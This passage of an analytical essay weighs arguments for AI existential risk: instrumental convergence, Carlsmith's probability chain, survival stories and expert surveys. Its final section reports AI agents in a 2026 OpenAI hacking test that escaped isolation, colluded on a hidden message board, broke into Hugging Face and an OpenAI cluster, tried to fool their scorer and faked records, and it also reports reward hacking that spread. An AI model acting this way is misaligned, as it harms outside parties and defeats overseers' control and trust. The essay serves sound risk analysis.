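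His main example is a robot that cleans houses. If its developers write a rule that rewards it for reducing dust, it will throw away valuable things that happen to be dusty and rip open the sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. They could add a rule about which objects to throw out, but nobody can define rubbish in a few lines of code. People can, however, rate the robot's work or let it watch a human cleaner, so that it learns a pattern they can't state. Systems already learn to recognise faces this way, although nobody can define a face in code. Until such techniques work well enough, developers won't have a house-cleaning robot that anyone wants, and they will notice that theirs only minimises dust long before it becomes superintelligent.

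If this is right, people can put capable systems to use only as quickly as they learn to give them suitable goals, which makes the problem somewhat less urgent. Garfinkel saw two ways things could still go wrong. First, harm is easier to miss in some jobs than in cleaning. A system that plans cities might learn enough to seem sensible while pursuing a slightly different goal from the one intended, and the bad effects might take years to appear. Second, someone who wants to cause destruction might carry on with the dust minimiser on purpose.

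Language models have strengthened part of Thorstad's case. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which replied that it wouldn't do this because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. A machine with that much understanding is unlikely to misread an instruction the way Russell described. But the answer shows only that the model understands what people want. A system could understand this and still pursue something else, as the orthogonality thesis allows, and a system hiding its goals would give the same reply. Thorstad's test therefore counts much more against the common reading of the paperclip story, in which people state the wrong goal, than against Yudkowsky's reading, in which training produces a goal that nobody stated.

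### Gaps in the case from goal-directed systems

Katja Grace's 2022 list of counterarguments, written for AI Impacts, starts with an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that advanced systems will be "goal-directed". She thinks this phrase covers very different things. A utility maximiser, at one extreme, always does whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. For example, an agent that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

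No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would be impossibly long, and many useful systems might be far from one. Grace describes a robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. These rules could keep a house reliably tidy without the robot ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy. She calls systems like this "weak pseudo-agents". If maximisers are so hard to direct safely, they will probably cause many small, annoying problems before they cause a catastrophe, so buyers might prefer weak pseudo-agents. Employers, too, often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

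Some people expect systems to turn themselves into maximisers, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace replies that the attempt may fail. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

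The other gaps Grace identifies concern how bad the systems' goals would be. People's values already differ, and a future run by a system whose values were as close to yours as your neighbour's are might be no worse than one run by your neighbour. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out a single component of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but image generators, which learn from examples, almost never do. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, since its real values could be almost anything.

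Finally, the danger depends on goals that reach far into the future. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't use her time to acquire resources for improving her chess.

In one of her scenarios, most customers want systems that turn an input into an output, as the early GPT models did, but companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours. That narrows the gap in the argument about goals that extend over time, though working for a few hours is still far short of wanting to control the future. Her point about learning from examples has held up better. It is still unclear whether these agents are anything like maximisers, and a system could probably do a long task well while staying close to the methods it learned in training.

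### What the recent philosophy adds

In "Instrumental divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examines how much follows about an agent from rationality alone. As Thorstad reports it, Gallow puts three constraints on what people may assume about an agent's desires and finds that, under them, very few goals are convergent. One of these is a tendency to keep options open. But wiping out or subduing humanity might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that tends to keep its options open also need not tend to make them as secure as possible.

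Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful, but we learn nothing about AI from saying so.

Tarsney tries to rescue what is right in the idea. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance about its goals, he draws its utilities at random. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He then compares situations by the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about in each, and defines power in three ways:

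| One situation gives more power than another if it offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| everything the other offers, and more | It is more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation |
| everything the other offers, with room to adjust the probabilities in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the more powerful situation |
| a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation, but not always more likely |

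Survival fits the top row fairly well, because a destroyed agent has no choices left and a surviving one could usually get the same result by doing nothing. An agent in the middle row will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power.

The bottom row is less demanding, and it also predicts less. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down gives a choice between two other sets of probabilities for the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers the upper option with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus one extra option. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one that prefers outcome 2 will go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either, despite the extra option.

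Tarsney admits that real choices nearly always close some possibilities while opening others, so the two stricter definitions seldom apply. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options. So in many situations, knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what an agent will do. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, because that power would give it almost every option that any alternative could offer, whatever its goals.

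This exception is uncomfortable because it means his results predict least about everyday decisions and most about the situation that people fear. But it doesn't restore the classic argument, because the agent in his model has random goals and maximises expected utility, and Garfinkel and Grace doubt that training will produce such an agent.

*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals by treating people's ability to override a system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. As the paper acknowledges, this establishes only an incentive. Whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage is an open empirical question. An obvious exception is a system whose main goal was to do what people decide, since it would have no clear reason to count being overruled as a disadvantage.

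### Replies from defenders

People who expect power-seeking can argue from training instead of relying on random goals. A system that learns to run a business for months will do better if it secures money, computing power and permissions early on, so training on long tasks may directly reward acquiring them. Grace's outline of the case, written for AI Impacts, includes a version of this argument. In it, a system that aims only to maximise a company's revenue might be useful to the company for some time, until it has enough influence to pursue that aim in blatantly harmful ways.

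This seems a better argument than counting reward functions, since it identifies a process that could produce the behaviour. How far the habit of acquiring resources would spread is uncertain. A good manager also learns to acquire resources, but mostly by asking for them. Trainers can penalise a system for taking things without permission, at least when they catch it. Amodei also doubts that practice on many tasks necessarily produces a general drive for power.

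Another reply is that bad behaviour may be hard to catch, because selection may favour systems that only appear to behave well. Garfinkel described this idea to Lempel and colleagues, though he said he didn't properly understand the intuitions behind it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people now use birth control. Training might similarly leave a system with goals quite different from the ones its developers rewarded. A sophisticated enough system might realise that people would stop using it if they found out, and so act as if it had the goals they wanted. Lempel objected that human goals still have a good deal to do with reproduction, so the result of evolution was hardly random.

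In the windows analogy, a deceptive system passes inspection about as often as an honest one, so the process does little to offset the number of bad designs. Instrumental convergence then becomes relevant again if the hidden goals are close to random. Lempel's objection is a reason to think they wouldn't be, but related goals can still lead to very different behavior in new circumstances, as birth control shows.

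A third reply is that the tendency needn't be universal. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad takes as his model, has the premise that "some such misaligned systems" will seek power over humans in ways that have a large impact. Thorstad asks for something much stronger, a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents. Suppose that companies train twenty separate models and that each has a one in twenty chance of developing a harmful drive for power. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, although 95% of models would be harmless on average. (If the models share their training methods, the chances aren't independent, so the chance of at least one would be lower, but several might go wrong together.)

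One harmful system would cause a catastrophe only if it were powerful enough, or had enough allies, to defeat the people and other systems that would try to stop it. The one-in-twenty figure is also invented. Without a general thesis about power-seeking, defenders have to get such a number from evidence about training. Thorstad is right that examples such as a simple game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests the keys opened don't provide that evidence.

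### Who needs the general thesis?

The classic argument does depend on AI systems seeking power whatever their goals, or nearly so. It concludes that a system will probably try to take over even though we don't know its goal, and that follows only if nearly all goals would lead a system to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares need this claim, or an equally strong one about what training produces, because they are nearly certain that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, and the weaker claim that some systems will seek power can't support that conclusion.

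Christiano's story of a sudden breakdown makes a weaker assumption, which is that training produces influence-seeking systems often enough for them to spread through the economy. The story would still work if most possible goals, or even most actual systems, were harmless. The same is true of Amodei's stories about a model with a paranoid personality or an extreme moral idea. Each requires a harmful system that is capable and persistent, and in several of them the system seeks power for one particular end or because of its temperament.

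Other scenarios, such as Christiano's slow story, gradual disempowerment and an accidental war between autonomous weapons, don't require any system to seek power. Even if Gallow, Thorstad and Garfinkel were right about everything in this debate, these scenarios would be no less likely.

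## If one argument fails, how far should the overall probability fall?

Suppose someone became worried about AI because of the classic argument, but now rejects two of its premises, the sudden jump and the universal drive for power. They should presumably worry less, but how much less?

Garfinkel was in roughly this position when he spoke to Lempel and colleagues, and he compared it to reading a published proof of a theorem in which one assumption seems false and a later step doesn't seem to follow. These problems don't show that the theorem is false, since somebody may be able to drop the assumption or fill in the missing step. But until somebody does, the proof is not a good reason to believe the theorem.

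Some flawed proofs have had true conclusions, and others false ones. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. The theorem was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, partly by building on Kempe's ideas. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that a convergent sum of infinitely many continuous functions is itself continuous, but Niels Henrik Abel produced a counterexample five years later.

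A forecast is different from a theorem, though. One good proof settles a theorem, whereas people usually believe a forecast for several partial reasons, and losing one of them leaves the others. If "|" stands for "given that", then

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe | unsound),

where "sound" means that the argument in question works. Take someone who thinks the classic argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and who puts the risk at 19% if it is and 1% if it isn't. Their overall figure is 10%, and it drops to 1% once they are sure the argument fails. A second person agrees about everything except that they put the risk without the argument at 9%. Their figure only drops from 14% to 9%. (All these numbers are invented.) Both have accepted the same refutation, but the second had other reasons to worry.

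Garfinkel was reluctant to give a number, but told Lempel and colleagues that his probability of an existential catastrophe from safety failures had fallen by "roughly an order of magnitude". He had become more concerned about other risks from AI, such as political instability, but not enough to offset that drop. In his 2020 question session, a reader suggested a rule of thumb of about 10% for people who are convinced by the classic arguments, and about 1% for people who reject them but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found this reasonable, but pointed out that the numbers were more or less his own. He also thought that anyone who was really convinced might have to go well above 10%. Another reader, who collects public estimates of this kind, told him that his range of 0.1% to 1% was the second lowest they had seen.

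How far Garfinkel's estimate fell depends a lot on what he believed at first. He had found the story in *Superintelligence* of a single agent causing havoc quite convincing, so most of his estimate rested on that scenario. Someone who had always worried about wars or a gradual loss of control could accept all his objections and hardly change their estimate.

### A chain of six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on a specific argument. It concerns systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation well enough to see what power would do for them. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

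| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous harm, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% | 14% |
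| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5%. In 2022 he added that his estimate had since risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the premises, so halving any one of them halves the total. If the objections to instrumental convergence lowered the third premise from 40% to 20%, the total would be about 2.6%. But a premise can still be true when an argument for it fails. Carlsmith only needs it to be hard in practice to build useful systems that don't seek power, not for nearly all goals to lead to power-seeking, and evidence about training is also relevant to that. A discontinuity isn't one of the premises, so giving it up affects the total only indirectly. For instance, people who see smaller failures coming have a better chance of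 stopping the process at the fifth step.

One objection to long chains is that they make almost anything look unlikely, because people are reluctant to call a step nearly certain and a little caution at every step compounds. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 80% give only 26%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A common example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. At 50% each, his chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who has survived the first three stages is plainly stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fourth should go up.

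Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they should already allow for this, but estimating them properly takes some imagination. Judging the fifth premise requires picturing a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. The problem has turned out to be hard in that world, which should raise the probability, but governments would also be badly frightened, which should lower it.

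Another objection is that the chain describes only one route to disaster. Dung (2025) points out in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that people could also cause a catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, which a calculation based on misalignment leaves out. He therefore regards the product of such a chain as a lower bound on the total probability. That is right unless the individual probabilities are too high, in which case the product could easily exceed the true figure.

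### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), turned the exercise round and asked how humanity might survive. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
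- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Humanity survives if any of these comes true, so destruction requires all four to fail. To get its probability, they multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They work this out for several imaginary people:

| Chance of success if the stories above it fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
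|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine about each story, but by a factor of 6,561 about destruction. (Someone who thinks each story has a chance of between 5% and 25% ends up anywhere from about 32% to 81%. The preprint gives the lower figure as 24%, apparently by mistake.)

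Cappelen and colleagues argue that nobody can justify the strong optimist's numbers. To keep people safe, a technical plateau would have to prevent more than superintelligence, because millions of systems no smarter than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment would have to succeed even though people and AI systems may want the same resources and people plan to control the systems. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly, because small risks accumulate.

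The last point depends on whether the risk falls over time. A constant risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 95% over 3,000 years. If the risk started at that level and halved every fifty years, the total would never exceed about 7%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would fall so smoothly. They expect that new capabilities will sometimes outpace existing safeguards, and that developers with a safe system will be tempted to make it more powerful.

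They conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". By one of their calculations, if you think there is at least a 20% chance that both plateaus fail, you can only put the probability of destruction below 5% if you are at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. This is a useful way to put the matter, but 75% is not extreme confidence, and plenty of engineers probably have it.

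These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, because his run only to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also count destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, which falls outside the accident claim. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

### Too high or too low?

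Dung objected that the four stories might not be the only ways to survive. There could be many superhuman systems, most of them misaligned, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, no human being has destroyed humanity so far because no individual is able to and large groups find it hard to coordinate. This scenario doesn't fit oversight as Cappelen and colleagues define it, because people don't do the detecting and disabling. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help either, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of, so survival stories give an upper bound on the risk.

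Both methods multiply the chances of several things going wrong. Carlsmith's calculation gives a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out other ways we could be destroyed, while the survival stories give an upper bound because they leave out other ways we could be saved. Dung recommends using both and looking at the range in between. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

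Cappelen and colleagues replied that he was right in principle, and they were happy to add a fifth story about many competing systems. But they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but you know enough about why people miss parties to think this unlikely.

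The comparison is not very reassuring, because there are many examples of people missing parties and none of people living alongside a superintelligence. The fifth story could also affect their main claim. If it had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of working once the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 4.4%, below the 5% they defend. The pessimist's 66% would still be 46%.

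They also consider how safe a world with many systems would be. Suppose every superintelligent system has an even chance of being aligned. With one system, people have an even chance of getting everything or nothing. With a large population of systems, half of them aligned, bargaining might leave people with about half the available resources, which most people would prefer to that gamble. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily, whatever the aligned ones did. Aligned systems could also be weaker, if aligning them makes them less capable.

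The exchange also shows that an objection can badly damage the classic argument but barely change the result of a model like this. Svarc had objected that instrumental convergence doesn't establish that AI systems would destroy anyone. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic, but replied that they needed instrumental convergence only to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. If it lowers that chance by five points, then dropping it raises the moderate optimist's figure for alignment from 50% to 55% and reduces the probability of destruction from 6.25% to about 5.6%.

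The moderate optimist's figure may also be wrong for another reason. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that if we have no idea how likely each layer is to hold, the relationships between the layers make destruction more probable than it first appears. In an invented example, there is an even chance that the world is "hard", so that each layer fails 80% of the time, or "easy", so that each fails 20% of the time. Taken alone, each layer fails half the time. But if the first fails, the world is probably hard, and the second then fails 68% of the time. The chance that all four fail is (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴)/2, or about 21%, more than three times the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

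*AI Survival Stories* allows for this in principle because its probabilities are conditional, but that is easy to forget when filling in the table. The same problem arises with safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends several layers of protection rather than one very dependable technique, because no technique is dependable enough on its own. But three layers may be hardly better than one if they all have the same weakness.

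### Separate paths and shared premises

Failures with a common cause make survival less likely than it looks. They also matter when an argument is refuted, because the refutation may affect one path to catastrophe or all of them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are three independent paths to an existential catastrophe, with probabilities of 6%, 5% and 3%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

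1 − (0.94 × 0.95 × 0.97) = 13.4%.

Now a critic shows that the first path is only a tenth as likely as people thought. Its probability drops to 0.6%, and the total drops to 8.4%. Even if the critic ruled out the first path, the total would still be 7.9%.

Next, suppose that all three paths need the same premise, for instance that AI systems become powerful enough to overpower people, and that this has a probability of 40%. If it is true, the paths have probabilities of 15%, 12.5% and 7.5%. Each path is then exactly as likely as before, because 40% of 15% is 6%, and so on. The total is

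0.4 × [1 − (0.85 × 0.875 × 0.925)] = 12.5%.

This total is almost the same as the first, but criticism affects it very differently. Halving the probability of the shared premise halves the total, to 6.2%, and cutting that probability to a tenth lowers the total to about 1.2%. Cutting only the first path's probability to a tenth, as before, leaves a total of 8.1%.

To decide how far to lower the overall probability, people need to know what else relied on the claim that failed. AI Impacts cautions that its ten arguments for existential risk are often not independent, so neither side can simply count them. If ten arguments share a doubtful premise, together they are not much stronger than one. A critic who refutes nine of them may also barely reduce the estimated risk if the tenth describes the most likely path to catastrophe.

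The other arguments can mostly do without the claims that critics have attacked most, the jump and the universal drive for power. Garfinkel has suggested that the classic argument and Christiano's stories share a simpler idea. If people build AI systems more powerful than themselves, and the systems' goals differ from theirs in some subtle but important way, people won't be able to stop them, and it may be hard to make sure beforehand that no such difference exists. Good evidence against this, such as a reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings, would damage the overall case much more than another objection to the jump. Even such a method would do little to prevent an accidental war, or gradual disempowerment, where the systems may all be doing what their owners want.

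The jump isn't a completely separate matter, though. Garfinkel said in the question session that two things must happen for people to wipe themselves out by accident with a misaligned system. A training method that looks promising must in fact produce murderous systems, and people must fail to notice until they have built one that can kill everyone. He was sceptical of both, and said that his doubts about the second were closely tied to his expectation of gradual progress. So the pace of progress matters for nearly every path that involves misalignment. If gradual progress reduced all three conditional probabilities in the example by a third, the total would fall from 12.5% to just under 9%, which is a substantial improvement but much smaller than a tenfold reduction.

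Few people have tried to calculate this with real numbers. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analysts disagree about how the scenarios fit together and what probabilities to put into them, so they usually describe several scenarios and seldom build an explicit model.

### How researchers divided the probability

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among the scenarios that could explain it. They sent the questions to 135 researchers in August 2020, a few weeks after Garfinkel's interview came out, and 75 answered.

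The list had five scenarios: a superintelligent system taking over as in the classic argument, the sudden breakdown and the slow loss of human influence that Christiano described, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, which supports Dung's view that a calculation based on one story will miss a good deal.

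If a person thinks the classic scenario would account for a tenth of the catastrophes, ruling it out should reduce their overall probability by only about a tenth, say from 5% to 4.5%. Garfinkel's tenfold drop would be justified on these grounds alone only if the scenario accounted for about nine-tenths of the catastrophes.

However, few respondents to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* were close to the median. In the survey, 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, 89% gave at least two such a probability, and 64% at least three. Someone who put most of their probability on a single scenario should lower their overall estimate a lot in response to a good objection to it, while a colleague who thought that scenario unlikely might have no reason to change theirs.

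The results are rough in other ways too. Everyone who answered worked in the field, so they had presumably already decided that the risk was worth their time. The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. It included humanity falling permanently short of its potential because it used AI poorly or too little, and one respondent later recalled not knowing whether to count such cases.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a more recent poll, but of AI models. The models' average estimate was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The main cause they gave was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competition between developers in 10%, and malicious use in almost none. The 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question about the overall probability disagreed much more, with a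 median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%.

The models' agreement is probably weak evidence about the risk, because developers train them on much the same text, including a lot of writing about rogue AI. Agreement among 241 people who had each thought about the question independently would be much stronger evidence.

### Is it a bad sign when the reasons change?

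According to Adamczewski, quite a few people stopped expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities but stayed worried about AI. This looks like the justification drift that Garfinkel warned about, and the jump may not have been why they were worried in the first place.

People sometimes keep a mistaken conclusion after abandoning the original argument for it. For centuries doctors bled their patients to balance the four humours. By the early nineteenth century, doctors such as François Broussais in Paris attributed disease to inflammation instead, but they still recommended bleeding. A conclusion can also be right even though the first argument for it fails. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation drive them. Physicists correctly replied that these forces are far too weak, but evidence from the sea floor showed in the 1960s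 that the continents do move.

One reply to Garfinkel is that people in the field had known about the flaws for years. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk on LessWrong since its early days, replied that he had pointed out problems with the classic arguments there, and that those arguments had never captured most of his reasons for pessimism. Garfinkel agreed that others had found the flaws before him. Hanson and Grace had published good criticisms more than a decade earlier.

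This answers the charge of drift against Wei Dai, but it makes everyone else's behaviour harder to explain. Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling, a few years earlier, that a sudden and very dangerous breakthrough might be close, and that all the existing criticisms were weak. By 2020 many people had become more relaxed, although little new evidence had come in. A 2018 post by Christiano against a sudden takeoff had changed a lot of minds, and Garfinkel could see no reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. He felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", and though he wasn't sure what, he suspected that people had deferred to each other too much. A commenter had seen some of this in 2016 and 2017, when people would spend a long time interpreting a few cryptic words that somebody had supposedly heard from somebody important.

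The same commenter doubted that many individuals had changed their minds. As they remembered it, staff at key organisations were already saying in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture, and most of the later change came from new people arriving with different views. Rohin Shah's experience was closer to Garfinkel's. If the commenter is right, the typical reasons for worrying about AI could change without anybody rationalising. There could still be a selection effect, because people who stop worrying about AI tend to leave the field, which leaves those who found another reason to worry.

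Another reply is that the classic premises were overextended rather than wrong. On this view, orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventual rapid progress were a rough first sketch that people mistook for the whole argument and have since filled in. Garfinkel accepted part of this, saying that he doesn't consider the first two theses false as usually stated, only nowhere near sufficient for a high level of risk. He wouldn't say the same of the claim that progress will jump suddenly. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to become much faster, but they disagreed about whether the change would be sudden and confined to one place. If it turns out to be gradual or widespread, that part of the classic argument was mistaken, not just exaggerated.

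Drift from old reasons to new ones is easier to excuse if people's confidence fell when they lost the old reasons, as Garfinkel's did. It is also easier to excuse if the new reasons came before the criticism. Christiano was already writing about a gradual loss of control in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out, so he can't have invented the idea to defend the book's conclusion against later criticism.

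The new reasons also have to be good, and in 2020 it was hard to tell whether they were. Garfinkel complained to Lempel and colleagues that he disagreed with most of the arguments people had worked out in detail, while the ones he found more plausible amounted to a few blog posts. He wouldn't have wanted millions of dollars or many people's careers to depend on those posts. An argument that short may go unrefuted only because nobody has tried to refute it. This is less of a problem in 2026, now that critics have gone through both Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories in print.

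## What have failures of real AI systems shown about these arguments?

For a long time people had to judge these arguments mostly by their reasoning, because AI systems had done little that could confirm or count against any of them. In 2025 and 2026, systems misbehaved often enough that people could compare the arguments with events.

The arguments lead to different predictions. If the general accident argument is right, AI systems should keep failing in unintended ways, and the failures should do more harm as the systems become more capable. That argument would be much weaker if the failures stopped, or if they stayed as trivial as a game-playing program circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. People who expect gradual progress predict that small failures will come before large ones, and that developers will notice and correct them in time. If the classic argument is right,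 a misaligned system will behave well until it is strong enough to act, so there should be little sign of the problem beforehand.

Misbehaviour is more informative than good behaviour, which could come from either a well-designed system or a misaligned one hiding its aims. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: that misaligned systems hide their aims competently from the start, and that they misbehave clumsily first. If, to use invented numbers, clumsy misbehaviour has a 10% chance of turning up on the first view and a 90% chance on the second, then seeing it makes the second view nine times as likely as the first. But this evidence comes only from systems that somebody caught, so it doesn't rule out others that hide their aims well enough to avoid detection.

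### Cheating that spread

The clearest laboratory case is Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment of late 2025, in which cheating during training led a model to misbehave in other ways. The experiment supports the premise that training can produce aims the developers never chose, but it does not show whether such a model could do much damage. A sceptic can add that changing the instructions was enough to stop the wider misbehaviour.

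Something similar may have happened outside an experiment a few months later. In 2026, OpenAI trained a research model that it did not intend to release. The company later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that training had rewarded complex cheating, and that this cheating had become more common as the run went on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That model caused most of the trouble in the best-documented failure so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Each agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using tools) had to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round both restrictions, and from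 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

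Their finding on motive is the most useful for judging the arguments. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. They had worked out how to produce the secret string without doing the task, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer did not check those records, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

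This supports the first step of the general accident argument about as directly as any event could. It also supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, because agents that aimed only to pass a test sought credentials, access and allies to help them do so. OpenAI noticed that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting whatever might be useful to the group. But there is no sign that any of them aimed to gain power beyond the test, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

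This evidence fits the classic argument less well, because these agents did not wait until they were strong enough to get away with misbehaving. Many wrote in their reasoning that their actions were unethical or outside their task, and then went ahead. Some experimented with falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, but those the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Where agents explained why they wanted to alter the record, they meant to fool the scorer, not people. This resembles the clumsy early deception that Garfinkel expected.

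The investigators had one large reservation about relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the material, which was far too much for them to read themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### How much was the test to blame?

Several facts support a sceptical reading of the incident. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, and had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its ordinary product set-up, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write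 Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

All this matters for how likely such failures are in normal use. A hundredfold reduction is large, and it recalls aviation, where accidents became rarer faster than aircraft became more dangerous. It is less reassuring when one agent can start something that others join. Suppose that 30,000 agents run at once and that each has a one in a thousand chance of setting up such a message board. About 30 of them would do it. If each agent became a hundred times safer, the chance that at least one did would still be

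1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The probabilities are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main board. Of the 533 agents active on it at the height of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Others refused, and OpenAI describes a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data. The ordinary safeguards would presumably also have made refusals more common, so 26% is probably too pessimistic even under these assumptions.

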